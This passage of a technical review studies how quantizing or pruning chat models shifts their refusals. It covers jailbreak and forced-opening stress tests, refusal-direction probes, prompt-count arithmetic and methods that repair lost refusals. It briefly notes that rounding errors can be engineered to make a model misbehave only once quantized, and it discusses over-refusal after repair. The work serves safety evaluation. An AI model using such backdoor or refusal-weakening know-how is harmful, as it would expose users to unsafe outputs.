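| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only the forced-start shift for Qwen2.5-3B and the free-start shift for Llama-3.2-3B are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of the requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. The judge's label moved toward harm on 68 requests and away from it on 33. The share of harmful replies also rose when no opening tokens were forced, from 1.6% to 4.3%, or from about 9 replies to 24.

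Kaya also labelled pairs of replies by hand, without seeing which build had produced which reply. For Qwen2.5-3B, these were the 101 pairs on which the judge's labels differed and 50 random pairs from the other 461. Of the 101 pairs, 34 had a harmful reply only from the 4-bit build and 9 only from the original. The human labels give a shift of +19.4 points when weighted to represent all 562 requests, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Only about 4.4 of those points come from the 101 pairs. The other 15 come from the 50 sampled pairs, some of which count as almost 16 requests each, so the sign of the estimate is much more certain than its size.

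The judge's labels differed from the human labels mainly on replies that the 128-token limit had cut off. Many of these opened with something like a refusal and had just begun to comply. Kaya counted them as harmful if they had clearly started to fulfill the request, but the judge usually did so only if they contained the harmful content itself. A second judge model, Llama Guard 3, gave a shift of +11.0 points.

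Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way. It complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits, with 54 changes toward refusing and 13 toward complying. The 8-bit build showed no significant change. The audits showed that the 4-bit build also refused more of the harmless requests written in jailbreak style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The evidence from the harmless requests is weaker because Kaya had not planned that comparison in advance and it rests on few changes. Of 210 requests, the 4-bit build newly refused 17 and stopped refusing 5.

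When Kaya forced Llama's replies to the jailbreak prompts to begin with "Sure, here is", the shift disappeared (−1.3 points). The shift therefore seems to come from how the 4-bit model begins a reply, which fits the earlier observation that the first few tokens can determine whether a model refuses or answers.

Kaya first saw the Llama effect in a trial with 200 other prompts, where it was −14.5 points. In the same trial, Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often at 4 bits. On the 400 new prompts, the Qwen effect shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction. Many audits use a few hundred prompts, so some of the shifts they report could also shrink on new prompts.

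General loss of ability doesn't explain the two shifts. Kaya measured ability by how much probability each build gave to the original model's harmless replies. By that measure, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least of the three models but had the largest shift. MXFP4, a different 4-bit format, damaged Qwen2.5-3B more than the default format did, yet barely changed its forced-start behaviour (−0.7 points). Kaya didn't run an ordinary ability test, such as mathematics, which might have ranked the builds differently.

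### Errors of the same size

Let W be a matrix of original weights and E its rounding error, so that W + E is the matrix in the 4-bit build. Kaya constructed models with the weights

W + a·E,

where a sets the size and sign of the error. With a = 1 this is the real build, a = −1 gives its mirror image, and a = ½ and a = 2 give half and double the error.

In the earlier rounding example, the weights 0.23, −0.41 and 0.07 became 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1, so E is −0.03, +0.01 and +0.03. The mirror image, 0.26, −0.42 and 0.04, is exactly as far from the original as the real build is, but each weight has moved in the opposite direction.

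Two other kinds of control keep the size of the error and destroy its pattern. Shuffled errors are the real ones in a random order within each group of 64 weights. In the example, the order +0.03, −0.03, +0.01 would give 0.26, −0.44 and 0.08. Gaussian errors are random draws from a bell curve, scaled so that each row of the matrix changes by as much as it does under rounding. Kaya made three of each for the two models that had shifted, and tested each model in the setting where its shift had appeared:

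| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image (a = −1) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error (a = ½) | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the error (a = 2) | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The six random errors average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average differs significantly from zero. If the size of the error alone caused the shift, the averages should have been near +6 and −10. In both models, the mirror image's estimate has the opposite sign to the real build's. Both mirror intervals just reach zero, so neither estimate is significant on its own, but each differs clearly from the real build's.

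A simple approximation accounts for most of the table. Suppose that changing weight j by a small amount changes the model's tendency to refuse by gⱼ times that amount. The total effect of a set of errors is then

g₁·E₁ + g₂·E₂ + g₃·E₃ + …

Reversing all the errors reverses the sum, and halving them halves it. Shuffling breaks any link between the errors and the effects, so the sum averages zero over many shuffles, although a single shuffle can give a sum well above or below zero. In the experiment, halving the errors produced 44% of the full shift in Qwen2.5-3B and 56% in Llama-3.2-3B. Doubling them produced about 1.7 times the full shift in both models.

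In Llama-3.2-3B, the half-size error lowered the log probability of the original model's replies by only 0.005 per token, but compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. People who check a build only by how well it predicts text would probably miss such a small change in log probability.

### What the random errors leave open

Kaya classifies both shifts as "rounding-specific", but the evidence supports calling each shift specific to the build. The approximation above would hold for any small error, so if a shuffled error happened to lower compliance, reversing its sign should also raise compliance. Kaya didn't make mirrored or scaled versions of the random errors, so the orderly response to a is not evidence that rounding has a special effect on refusal.

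Six draws also give only a rough idea of how far random errors can move a model. In Llama-3.2-3B they range from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The real build's −10.3 lies outside that range, but if its rounding error were a seventh random draw, it would have a one-in-seven chance of giving the lowest result. This makes little difference to someone using the build, because the rounding error and its effect are fixed.

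A smaller part of the Llama shift may come from the model itself, whatever the sign of the error. Averaging the results for the real build and its mirror image estimates this part. For Llama-3.2-3B, it is −3.3 points, about a third of the full shift, with an interval that just reaches zero. The three shuffled errors also lowered compliance, by an average of 4.8 points, while the three Gaussian ones raised it by an average of 2.5. This difference could come from the mix of large and small errors in each group of 64 weights, which shuffling preserves, but with three draws of each kind it could also be chance.

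In Qwen2.5-3B, another quantization method, AWQ, produced nearly the same shift as the default method (+4.8 points). llama.cpp's Q4_K_M produced none, although it uses as many bits per weight as another build that did shift the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, MXFP4 reduced compliance by 16.0 points, the same direction as the default method, even though its errors are almost uncorrelated with the default method's. If the direction depended only on the pattern of errors, two unrelated patterns would agree half the time, so this one agreement could reflect either chance or a tendency of the model to refuse more when disturbed.

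In the earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues, random noise could also make a model favour one option position. They found no property of the weights that distinguished noise from rounding. The sum of the squared weights, for example, rose by about 1.3% with rounding and 1.2% with noise. They mention two differences that could matter but tested neither. Rounding sets 16% of the 4-bit weights to exactly zero. Its errors also follow from the weights, so they could be consistent from layer to layer, unlike independent noise.

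Kaya's experiment covers two combinations of model and setting, using models of about 3 billion parameters that always chose the most likely next token. Most of the figures come from a judge that is itself a 4-bit model from the Qwen2.5 family, and one person supplied all the human labels. The controls disturb the whole network at once, so they can't show which layers produce a shift.

### The refusals that break first

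It may be possible to predict which refusals are at risk even if the direction of the overall shift is unpredictable. In *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization*, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared random weight noise with real 4-bit errors, looking at the margin of the reply's first token. According to Kaya's summary, the refusals that broke were the weakest ones in the original model.

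The noise model predicted fewer flips than the real errors caused. Shewale and colleagues found the same shortfall in some judges that write out a verdict, but not in reward models that give a single score. Noise that matches the real errors' average size can therefore underestimate how many written decisions change.

A test of the first token also doesn't measure what happens later in a reply. Many of the truncated Qwen2.5-3B replies in Kaya's experiment began like refusals and then turned toward compliance, and this test would have counted them as refusals. Weak refusals also don't determine the net shift on their own, because requests that a model only just grants can flip toward refusal.

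### How far random changes can go

Refusal can survive surprisingly large random changes to a model's weights. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters step by step in random directions, and measured attack success on 80 plain harmful requests at every step. Attack success stayed about as low as before near the original weights, then rose abruptly beyond a certain distance. They call the safe region a "safety basin". General knowledge scores, by contrast, were highest at the original weights and declined gradually as the change grew.

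Peng and colleagues measured distance as a fraction of the size of each layer's weights, and tested distances up to half. In Kaya's models, the default 4-bit error was typically about 9% of the size of a weight matrix. A random change of that relative size is well inside the tested range, though the width of the basin differs between models.

A model can have a flat basin and still shift in Kaya's tests because of the requests those tests use. The four original models answered at most 2.5% of a larger set of plain harmful requests, so most of their refusals presumably had wide margins. Kaya's forced openings and jailbreak prompts bring many more decisions close to the boundary. Peng and colleagues also found that the success of jailbreak prompts was very sensitive to small weight changes, and that some changed models resisted them much better than the original. However, their Llama 2 test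 had only six such prompts, and some came from a method that searches for text that works on one exact set of weights, so almost any change might stop them from working.

Another of their results suggests that random errors in the weights tend to push some models' refusal rates in one direction. Without its usual system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), Vicuna-7B-v1.3 was least safe at its original weights, and small random changes in either direction made it refuse more harmful requests. Because reversing the sign of the change didn't reverse its effect, the effects of random errors need not average to zero in every model, although they roughly did in Kaya's two.

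Outside the basin, models shift more clearly toward answering. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* applies the margin formula to refusal, so a refusal with margin m flips with probability Φ(−m/σ). However large σ becomes, this probability can't exceed one half, because noise that averages zero is as likely to strengthen a refusal as to weaken it. The nearly complete loss of refusals that Peng and colleagues observed therefore requires a systematic push toward answering, which could come from a fading signal that the request is harmful. They counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, which would include gibberish, but they report that replies were still fluent where attack success was high.

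*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the basin of Qwen2.5-7B by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to its weights. The average safety score stayed at or above 0.9. From this, the paper derives a lower limit on safety after further training, which falls as training moves the weights further from their original values. The limit holds for weight changes in any direction, but it applies to models with the random noise added again, so it doesn't guarantee the safety of any particular model.

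Resisting random changes does not protect a model against deliberate ones. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. An attacker can also engineer rounding errors so that a model behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once quantized.

### The refusal direction

A measurement inside the model would be useful if it showed which builds had shifted without the need to judge thousands of replies. The most common candidate is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. While a language model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Chhabra and Khalili averaged these lists over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first:

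r = average(harmful) − average(harmless).

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), r is (2, 0), and only the first number distinguishes the two kinds of request. Real lists contain thousands of numbers. The calculation gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and Chhabra and Khalili chose the one that best controlled refusal on separate requests.

They checked this control in two ways. Ablation removes the part of an activation x that lies along the direction,

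x′ = x − r̂·(r̂ᵀx),

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1 and r̂ᵀx is the projection, or how far x extends along the direction. In the example, (2.5, 0.7) becomes (0, 0.7). The models then answered many more harmful requests. Adding r to the activations for harmless requests had the opposite effect and made the models refuse them. Both results held in every pruned and quantized model they tested, so a single direction still controlled refusal after compression.

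The direction itself had often moved. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles:

| Compression | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8(), 8 bits | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions as the sample | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Wanda, refused requests as the sample | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | not reported |

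Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because quantization keeps the original refusal direction. Their attack results fit this poorly. In both models, the Wanda build made with refused requests has a lower cosine with the original direction than the other Wanda build, but it resisted adversarial text better.

The cosines are also hard to compare, because the best candidate often came from a different layer or token position after pruning. Two directions from different places in a network can differ even if nothing about refusal has changed. The only pruned build whose direction came from the same layer and position as the original's also had the highest cosine, 0.902.

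### Four probes of dangerous builds

Kadadekar tested internal measurements on builds with much larger losses. The follow-up to the 51-version audit covers the six original models and their 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, seven of which had lost many refusals while keeping their writing quality. It used four kinds of measurement:

- The cosine similarity between the build's refusal direction and the original's was above 0.97 in every build, including the dangerous ones.
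- The uncertainty of the first token did not separate dangerous builds from harmless ones. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146*, which describes the same experiment, adds that AWQ increased this uncertainty and GPTQ decreased it, although both methods produced dangerous builds.
- Changes in the model's confidence were unrelated to whether a build was dangerous.
- Neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts absorbed 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others. This held across the builds in general, so it didn't identify the dangerous ones.

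With 11 compressed builds, Kadadekar could have missed a moderate relationship. But the measure stayed above 0.97 while one model's refusal rate fell by 68 points, so it doesn't work as a safety check.

Refusal can weaken while the refusal direction r̂ stays the same, because the direction doesn't determine how far a request moves the activations along it. For example, the projection of harmful requests onto r̂ could drop from 5 to 3, which may be too low for the model to refuse, without any change in r̂. The projection is therefore a more promising measure than the cosine.

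### Projections in shifted and unshifted builds

Kaya measured the projection at the point where the model starts to generate, using the same prompts as in the behavioural tests. If the projection explained the shifts, it should have fallen in the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B and risen in the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B. It fell by 0.80 in the Qwen model and rose by 0.13 in the Llama model, and the mirror images moved it the other way.

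Across the other builds, a lower projection did not consistently come with higher compliance. In Qwen2.5-3B, one Gaussian error lowered the projection by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, but neither made the model significantly more compliant. The default 4-bit build lowered it by 1.42 in the free start, where compliance didn't rise. In Llama-3.2-3B, doubling the rounding error reduced compliance the most, even though it lowered the projection, which should have meant fewer refusals.

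Kaya also calculated rank correlations between the change in projection and the change in compliance. They were −0.44 over 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B, which could be chance, and −0.54 over 14 builds of Llama-3.2-3B, which is barely significant. The projection may be one of several things that affect refusal, but a developer couldn't use it to decide which builds to release.

Prosvirnin and colleagues used a different internal measure, a score meant to separate dangerous prompts from safe ones. Quantization to 8 bits hardly changed this separation. A related measure of the model's response to dangerous prompts weakened in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B after quantization. Yet both models refused harmful requests slightly more often at 4 bits than at 16, so the internal change did not predict whether refusals would rise or fall.

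### A diagnostic for the key-value cache

Internal measurements may work better when one fault destroys many refusals, as can happen when serving software quantizes the key-value cache. The cache stores lists of numbers, and a channel is one position in those lists. If all channels share a scale, a few with very large values force coarse rounding on the rest, as a single weight of 7 did in the earlier example. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* argues that the collapse depends on whether the channels that carry refusal overlap with these outliers.

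*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* uses a 20-prompt diagnostic to sort models into three groups. In the first, outliers drown out the refusal signal. In the second, the outliers carry the signal, and in the third, the signal is spread over several layers and weakens across them. The paper reports that the diagnostic predicted the order in which eight models recovered when the cache used a separate scale for each channel, and describes this as indirect evidence.

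That study's version of the diagnostic counts how many refusals flip, so it is partly a small behavioural test. Its theory gives the probability that a model will stop refusing a request it currently refuses. The diagnostic could help find models whose refusals will collapse, but it cannot predict an increase in refusals like the one in Llama-3.2-3B.

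## Testing and repairing a compressed or edited model

No internal measurement reliably identifies the builds whose refusals have shifted, so someone has to test how each build behaves. Often that is not the original developer, because other people make many of the builds. Cloudflare, for example, released Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one of several given answers to a question, and the organisation ggml-org published 8-bit and 4-bit copies. TurinTech compared those copies with the original on 2,000 questions about ordinary decisions, not safety, and the 4-bit copy gave the same answer as the original 96.9% of the time. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, which cites this test, counts 191 derivatives of the Clef models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

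Other builds seem to be published without any such test. In November 2026 Khan and Tiwari searched Hugging Face for copies of Laya, the decision model they had compressed. They found nine 8-bit builds and no evaluation of how many decisions had changed. They read only the names and dates of the repositories, so some of the pages may describe tests. An 8-bit build may change many decisions. When Khan and Tiwari converted Laya to 8 bits with a standard PyTorch function, 30% of its decisions changed. Keeping one kind of layer at full precision cut that to 2.9%.

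Published results for chat models are hard to recheck. Kadadekar looked for a public collection of the complete replies that one chat model and its compressed copies gave to the same harmful prompts, but found none. Without those replies, other researchers can't check the results with a different judge.

### What changes without any compression

When testers compare a model with its compressed copy, they often change more than the weights. They may run the two in different programs or let the software group the requests differently. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland measured the effects of these other changes separately for Clef and its 9-billion-parameter sibling, Clef-flash. The table shows how many of the same 2,400 decisions changed. vLLM and llama.cpp are programs that run models.

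| What changed | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, original weights | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, original weights | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit copy | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit copy | 20 | 22 |
| Different program, original weights | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Eight requests at a time instead of one | 8 | 15 |
| Different code for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit quantization | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
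| 4-bit quantization | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The 4-bit formats changed 3.50% to 5.79% of the decisions, while causes other than quantization changed at most 0.92%, so the 4-bit effects are real. Some of the 8-bit effects are much closer to the noise. One 8-bit copy of Clef-flash changed 21 decisions, about as many as restarting the 4-bit copy did.

A single restart can understate the noise. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 4-bit Clef three times. Two of the runs differed from each other on 4 decisions, but each differed from the third on 22. Each run changed 137 to 139 decisions compared with the original model, so restarting affected which close decisions flipped but had little effect on the total.

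These results suggest that a tester should run the original and the copy in the same program, restart the copy more than once, and record which code the program uses. In the software version that Blagojevich and Sunderland used, the choice between three implementations of one layer type depended on which packages were installed, and nothing reported the choice.

Chat models may need these precautions even more, since a small early difference can change the rest of a reply. The same study cites Pape and colleagues (2026), who found that changing only the program moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. It also cites Patodiya (2026), who found that when the server reused stored results from earlier prompts, repeated runs of the same agent diverged in 37.4% of episodes at 16 bits and 82.5% at 4 bits. With this reuse turned off, every run repeated exactly.

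A restart doesn't test the rest of the procedure, such as the conversion software and the judge. To test those, a tester can add a control build that should behave almost the same as the original, as Kaya did with 8-bit copies. If the control refuses much more or less often than the original, the set-up is probably the cause, for example a missing marker in the chat format. If only individual labels change, the tester learns how many such changes to expect from small differences in wording.

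The test should also record what the answers changed to. One 4-bit copy of Clef answered 1,000 of the 31,275 public questions differently from Clef. Of these answers, 436 changed from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another, so the score fell by only six questions. The 4-bit copies of Clef-flash gave ratings closer to the middle of the scale, though by no more than 0.13 of a point. They also changed 2.0% to 2.6% of their answers to requests that fitted none of the permitted categories, compared with 0.2% for requests that did fit. These changes went in both directions, so the share of non-fitting requests that the copies recognised did not measurably fall.

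### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a share f of the labels flip between the original and the copy, and the net shift is d. Each prompt adds +1, −1 or 0 to the balance of flips, so the net shift measured on n prompts has a standard error of about √(f/n). A test at the 5% level detects a shift if the measured value lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that mark 80% of the time, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors away from zero. This gives

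n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · f / d².

If 15% of the labels flip and the tester wants to detect a net shift of 5 points,

n ≈ 7.84 · 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470.

With a true shift of that size, about 47 labels would flip in one direction and 24 in the other. At the same flip rate, detecting a 10-point shift takes about 120 prompts, and a 2-point shift about 2,940.

Testing both models on the same prompts requires far fewer prompts, because it removes most of the variation that comes from some requests being easier to refuse than others. If the two models answered different prompts and each refused about half of them, the tester would need about 1,570 prompts per model to detect the same 5-point shift.

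Testing one kind of request takes 470 prompts, so a tester who wants separate results for harmful requests, harmless requests and three languages needs 470 for each of the five groups. Running five tests at the 5% level also raises the chance of a false alarm. Using the 1% level for each test lowers that chance but requires about 700 prompts per group.

A non-significant result does not prove that the build is unchanged. With 470 prompts and 15% flips, the 95% interval is the measured shift plus or minus about 3.5 points, so a measured shift of zero is compatible with a true shift of 3 points. A tester should decide beforehand how large a shift is acceptable, and approve the build only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

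The flip rate is unknown before the test, but a short trial can estimate it. Random sampling of replies adds flips unrelated to compression, so the test needs more prompts. The result applies only to the build tested, because another build with the same number of bits can change in the opposite direction.

### What to ask

The prompts should include harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, each in both plain and jailbreak style. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused jailbreak-style prompts more often whether or not the request was harmful, and testing only harmful requests would have made this look like an improvement. Testers should report refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately, because averaging them could hide a rise in one and a fall in the other.

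Each important language needs its own test prompts. Pruning barely affected Qwen3-8B's reading accuracy in English but lowered it by more than 20 points in Swahili, a difference that an average over languages would have partly hidden. A language model judging the replies may also be weaker in a rare language, so someone who reads that language should check a sample.

Tests should include both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A compressed model can pick the right answer from a list even when it no longer produces that answer itself, and the same may be true of safe answers. If a model's open-ended replies have become gibberish, a multiple-choice score may be the only evidence of what knowledge it retains.

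Prompts unlike those used in development deserve a place too. Khan and Tiwari compared familiar kinds of question with public benchmark questions that Laya was not trained for:

| Change to Laya | Familiar questions changed | Public questions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights (bfloat16) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 6-bit weights | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 4-bit weights | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Top 6 layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |

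Laya was close to guessing on many of the public questions, which made its answers easy to flip. The figures may therefore overstate how often answers would change in a model that handles new questions well. Still, a developer who tested only familiar questions would have expected the 4-bit copy to change one decision in 23, when it changed one in five on unfamiliar questions.

An unlearned model should differ from the original on the knowledge it was meant to lose, so a model retrained without the forget set is a better baseline there. If retraining is too expensive, as it often is, a tester can at least check that the forgotten answers have not simply become the least likely options. For everything else, the original remains the right comparison, especially on neighbouring topics and on unrelated questions worded like the forgotten ones, where side effects tend to occur.

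The tester should then repeat the whole test after quantization, because quantizing to 4 bits can restore text the model had been made to forget. The test should cover more than one quantization format, since this recovery depends on how many weights share a scale. It should also check for both the exact text and the facts, because in one experiment the model reproduced the wording again but its question-answering scores did not rise.

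### Screening builds by how their refusals begin

Fully testing every build takes a lot of work when a model has dozens of them. Kadadekar proposes a quicker screen, the Refusal Template Stability Index, to decide which builds need the full test. Chat models often refuse with stock openings such as "I cannot", and in the 51-version audit the dangerous builds tended to lose them. Their remaining refusals were longer and began in more varied ways.

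The screen compares four properties of the refusals before and after compression: the share with the most common opening, the number of different openings per refusal, how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings, and their average length. The score is

w₁·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂ + w₃·φ₃ + w₄·φ₄,

where φ is the size of each change, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 across all the builds in the study. A property gets a larger weight w if it correlates more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk and a score of 0.40 or more as high risk. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, which had lost 68 points of refusal, the share with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Its score was 0.43.

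Of the 45 compressed builds, the screen classed 23 as low risk and flagged the other 22 for testing. Those 22 included all ten dangerous builds, meaning those that had lost many refusals but kept their writing quality. The number of different openings alone would have caught nine of the ten, while the change in refusal rate alone caught only eight. The second result is surprising because a large fall in refusals is part of the definition of a dangerous build. It suggests that the refusal rates used in the screen and in the definition came from different prompts or labels.

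The perfect result is weaker evidence than it seems because Kadadekar chose the four properties and the cutoffs using the same 45 builds on which the screen was tested. Recalculating the weights without each build in turn gave the same result, but the properties and cutoffs stayed fixed. Even without this problem, detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate of 72%. The models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and all the prompts were single requests in English. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the screen for other models and prompts.

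The screen also misses builds that stop refusing altogether. When Kadadekar applied it to published replies from two different models, one of which had refused none of 100 requests, the score was 0.0, or low risk, because there were no refusals to compare. Kadadekar treated this as missing data, and an automatic check would have to do the same. The score also can't show the direction of a change, because it uses only the size of each change. Since a tester has to collect replies to harmful prompts to calculate the score, counting the refusals among them takes little extra work.

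### Restoring refusals

If a build fails, the simplest remedy is to choose another, perhaps one that uses more bits or a different method. Researchers have developed repairs for cases where that isn't practical.

Q-resafe, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced along with their audit, trains the quantized model to prefer the original's replies to its own. It sends each prompt to both models and treats the original's reply as the better one. The loss is

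−log σ(β · [change in log probability of the original's reply − change in log probability of the quantized model's reply]),

where both changes are relative to the quantized model before the repair, σ is the logistic function and β is a setting. The loss falls as the original's reply gains on the other one. To limit side effects, the method updates only the weights whose product with the gradient is largest, the quantity that SNIP uses for pruning.

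When 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat were made with harmless training conversations, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time with Q-resafe and 17% to 42% of the time with the three other methods that involve training. The unquantized model's rate was 0.3%. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, the repaired copy's rate of 10.1% was also close to the original's 9.2%. The damage doesn't seem to be confined to a few weights, because these results required updating 60% of them. When only 20% were updated, the Llama rate was 13.9%. Training all the weights on the same preferences worked just as well but took longer, so most of the repair comes from the preference training, and selecting weights saves computing time.

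For AWQ, which involves no training, Chen and colleagues instead kept the selected weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. In the test with sampling settings chosen to weaken refusal, attack success at one setting fell from 37.1% to 30.6%, close to the original model's 29.8%. The resulting model needs more memory than an ordinary 4-bit one.

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair a different kind of damage, the loss of refusals when somebody fine-tunes a chat model on new data. They first train a simple classifier for each layer of the original chat model to separate harmful from harmless prompts by their activations h. Its score is w·h + b, which is positive for harmful prompts. They then quantize the fine-tuned model and adjust the scaling and clipping of its numbers with two aims. For harmless prompts, each layer's output should stay as it was.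 For harmful ones, the method minimises

log(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

which is 2.13 for a score of −2 but only 0.13 for a score of +2. This pushes harmful prompts back to the side where the original model recognised them.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on instructions, a tenth of which were harmful. This raised the share of harmful replies to 44.2%, and the repair with 8-bit weights and activations lowered it to 8.7%. Accuracy on a general knowledge exam fell only from 48.3% to 47.8%. With 4-bit weights and activations, harmful replies fell further, to 2.9%, but exam accuracy dropped to 28.4%, not far above guessing, and the replies became less coherent. Tan and colleagues call the lower harm score meaningless in that case.

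A third method tries to prevent the damage during quantization. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, start from the idea that a quantized chat model may slip back toward its base model. Their loss is

KL(chat, quantized) − 0.75 · KL(base, quantized),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between next-token probabilities. Minimising the loss pulls the quantized model toward the chat model and pushes it away from the base model. The chat term covers the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely, and the base term covers the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. Without this restriction, strong pushing made the model useless at predicting text. The method needs no safety data, only 128 samples of ordinary text.

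On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% at full precision. With 4-bit weights and activations, it scored 57.5% with the best existing method and 60.1% with the new method, which recovered about half the loss. The gain was 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. The Llama-3.1 result is probably somewhat inflated, because Wee and colleagues appear to have picked the weight of 0.75 using the same test. The four other weights they tried gave 58.1% to 59.0%.

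Their results also limit the idea behind the method, since a badly damaged chat model does not just turn back into its base model. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.3%, but the chat model scored 37.5% after simple rounding, and its general abilities collapsed.

None of these evaluations shows that the repaired models still answer harmless requests. Chen and colleagues and Tan and colleagues measured general ability but not over-refusal, which SafetyBench can't detect. Exam questions help little because they seldom resemble dangerous requests. The risk of over-refusal seems highest for Q-realign, since a harmless question about killing a computer program may lie close to the harmful prompts that the method pushes away. Q-resafe could preserve helpful answers if its training prompts include many such questions and the original model answered them well. A developer who uses any of these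 methods should therefore repeat the test with harmless requests after the repair.

### Repairing classifiers

A classifier that has drifted toward the majority class may need only a new decision threshold. In the log-odds example, a positive score means "majority", and the prior adds 2.20 to every score. When the evidence shrinks to 0.7 of its original strength, subtracting 0.66 from every score shrinks the prior by the same factor, to 1.54. This restores all the original decisions and raises recall for the rare class from 47.7% back to 62.8%. In practice, an engineer would choose the threshold on held-out examples, as Iofinova and colleagues did for facial attributes. A new threshold can't restore lost information, and the falling average precision for rare diseases indicates such a loss. In that case, the network needs further training, with more weight on errors in the rare class or more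 examples of it. Both usually reduce accuracy somewhat on the majority class, and neither helps if the damage falls on unusual examples within a common class.

Compressing a model sometimes leaves its decisions intact but makes its confidence wrong. After Khan and Tiwari deleted six layers from Laya, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Dividing all its scores by a single number, called a temperature, reduced the gap to 3.6% without changing any decision. They chose the temperature without using correct answers. On a new question format, this method left a gap of 7.1%, compared with 14.8% when they used correct answers to choose the temperature.

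If the original model is still available, it can handle the difficult cases. Blagojevich and Sunderland had compressed copies of Clef-flash send the original the questions they were least confident about. Sending 17% to 18% of the public questions brought agreement with the original to between 99.5% and 99.7%. On their own operational data, reaching that level of agreement required sending 26% to 30%.
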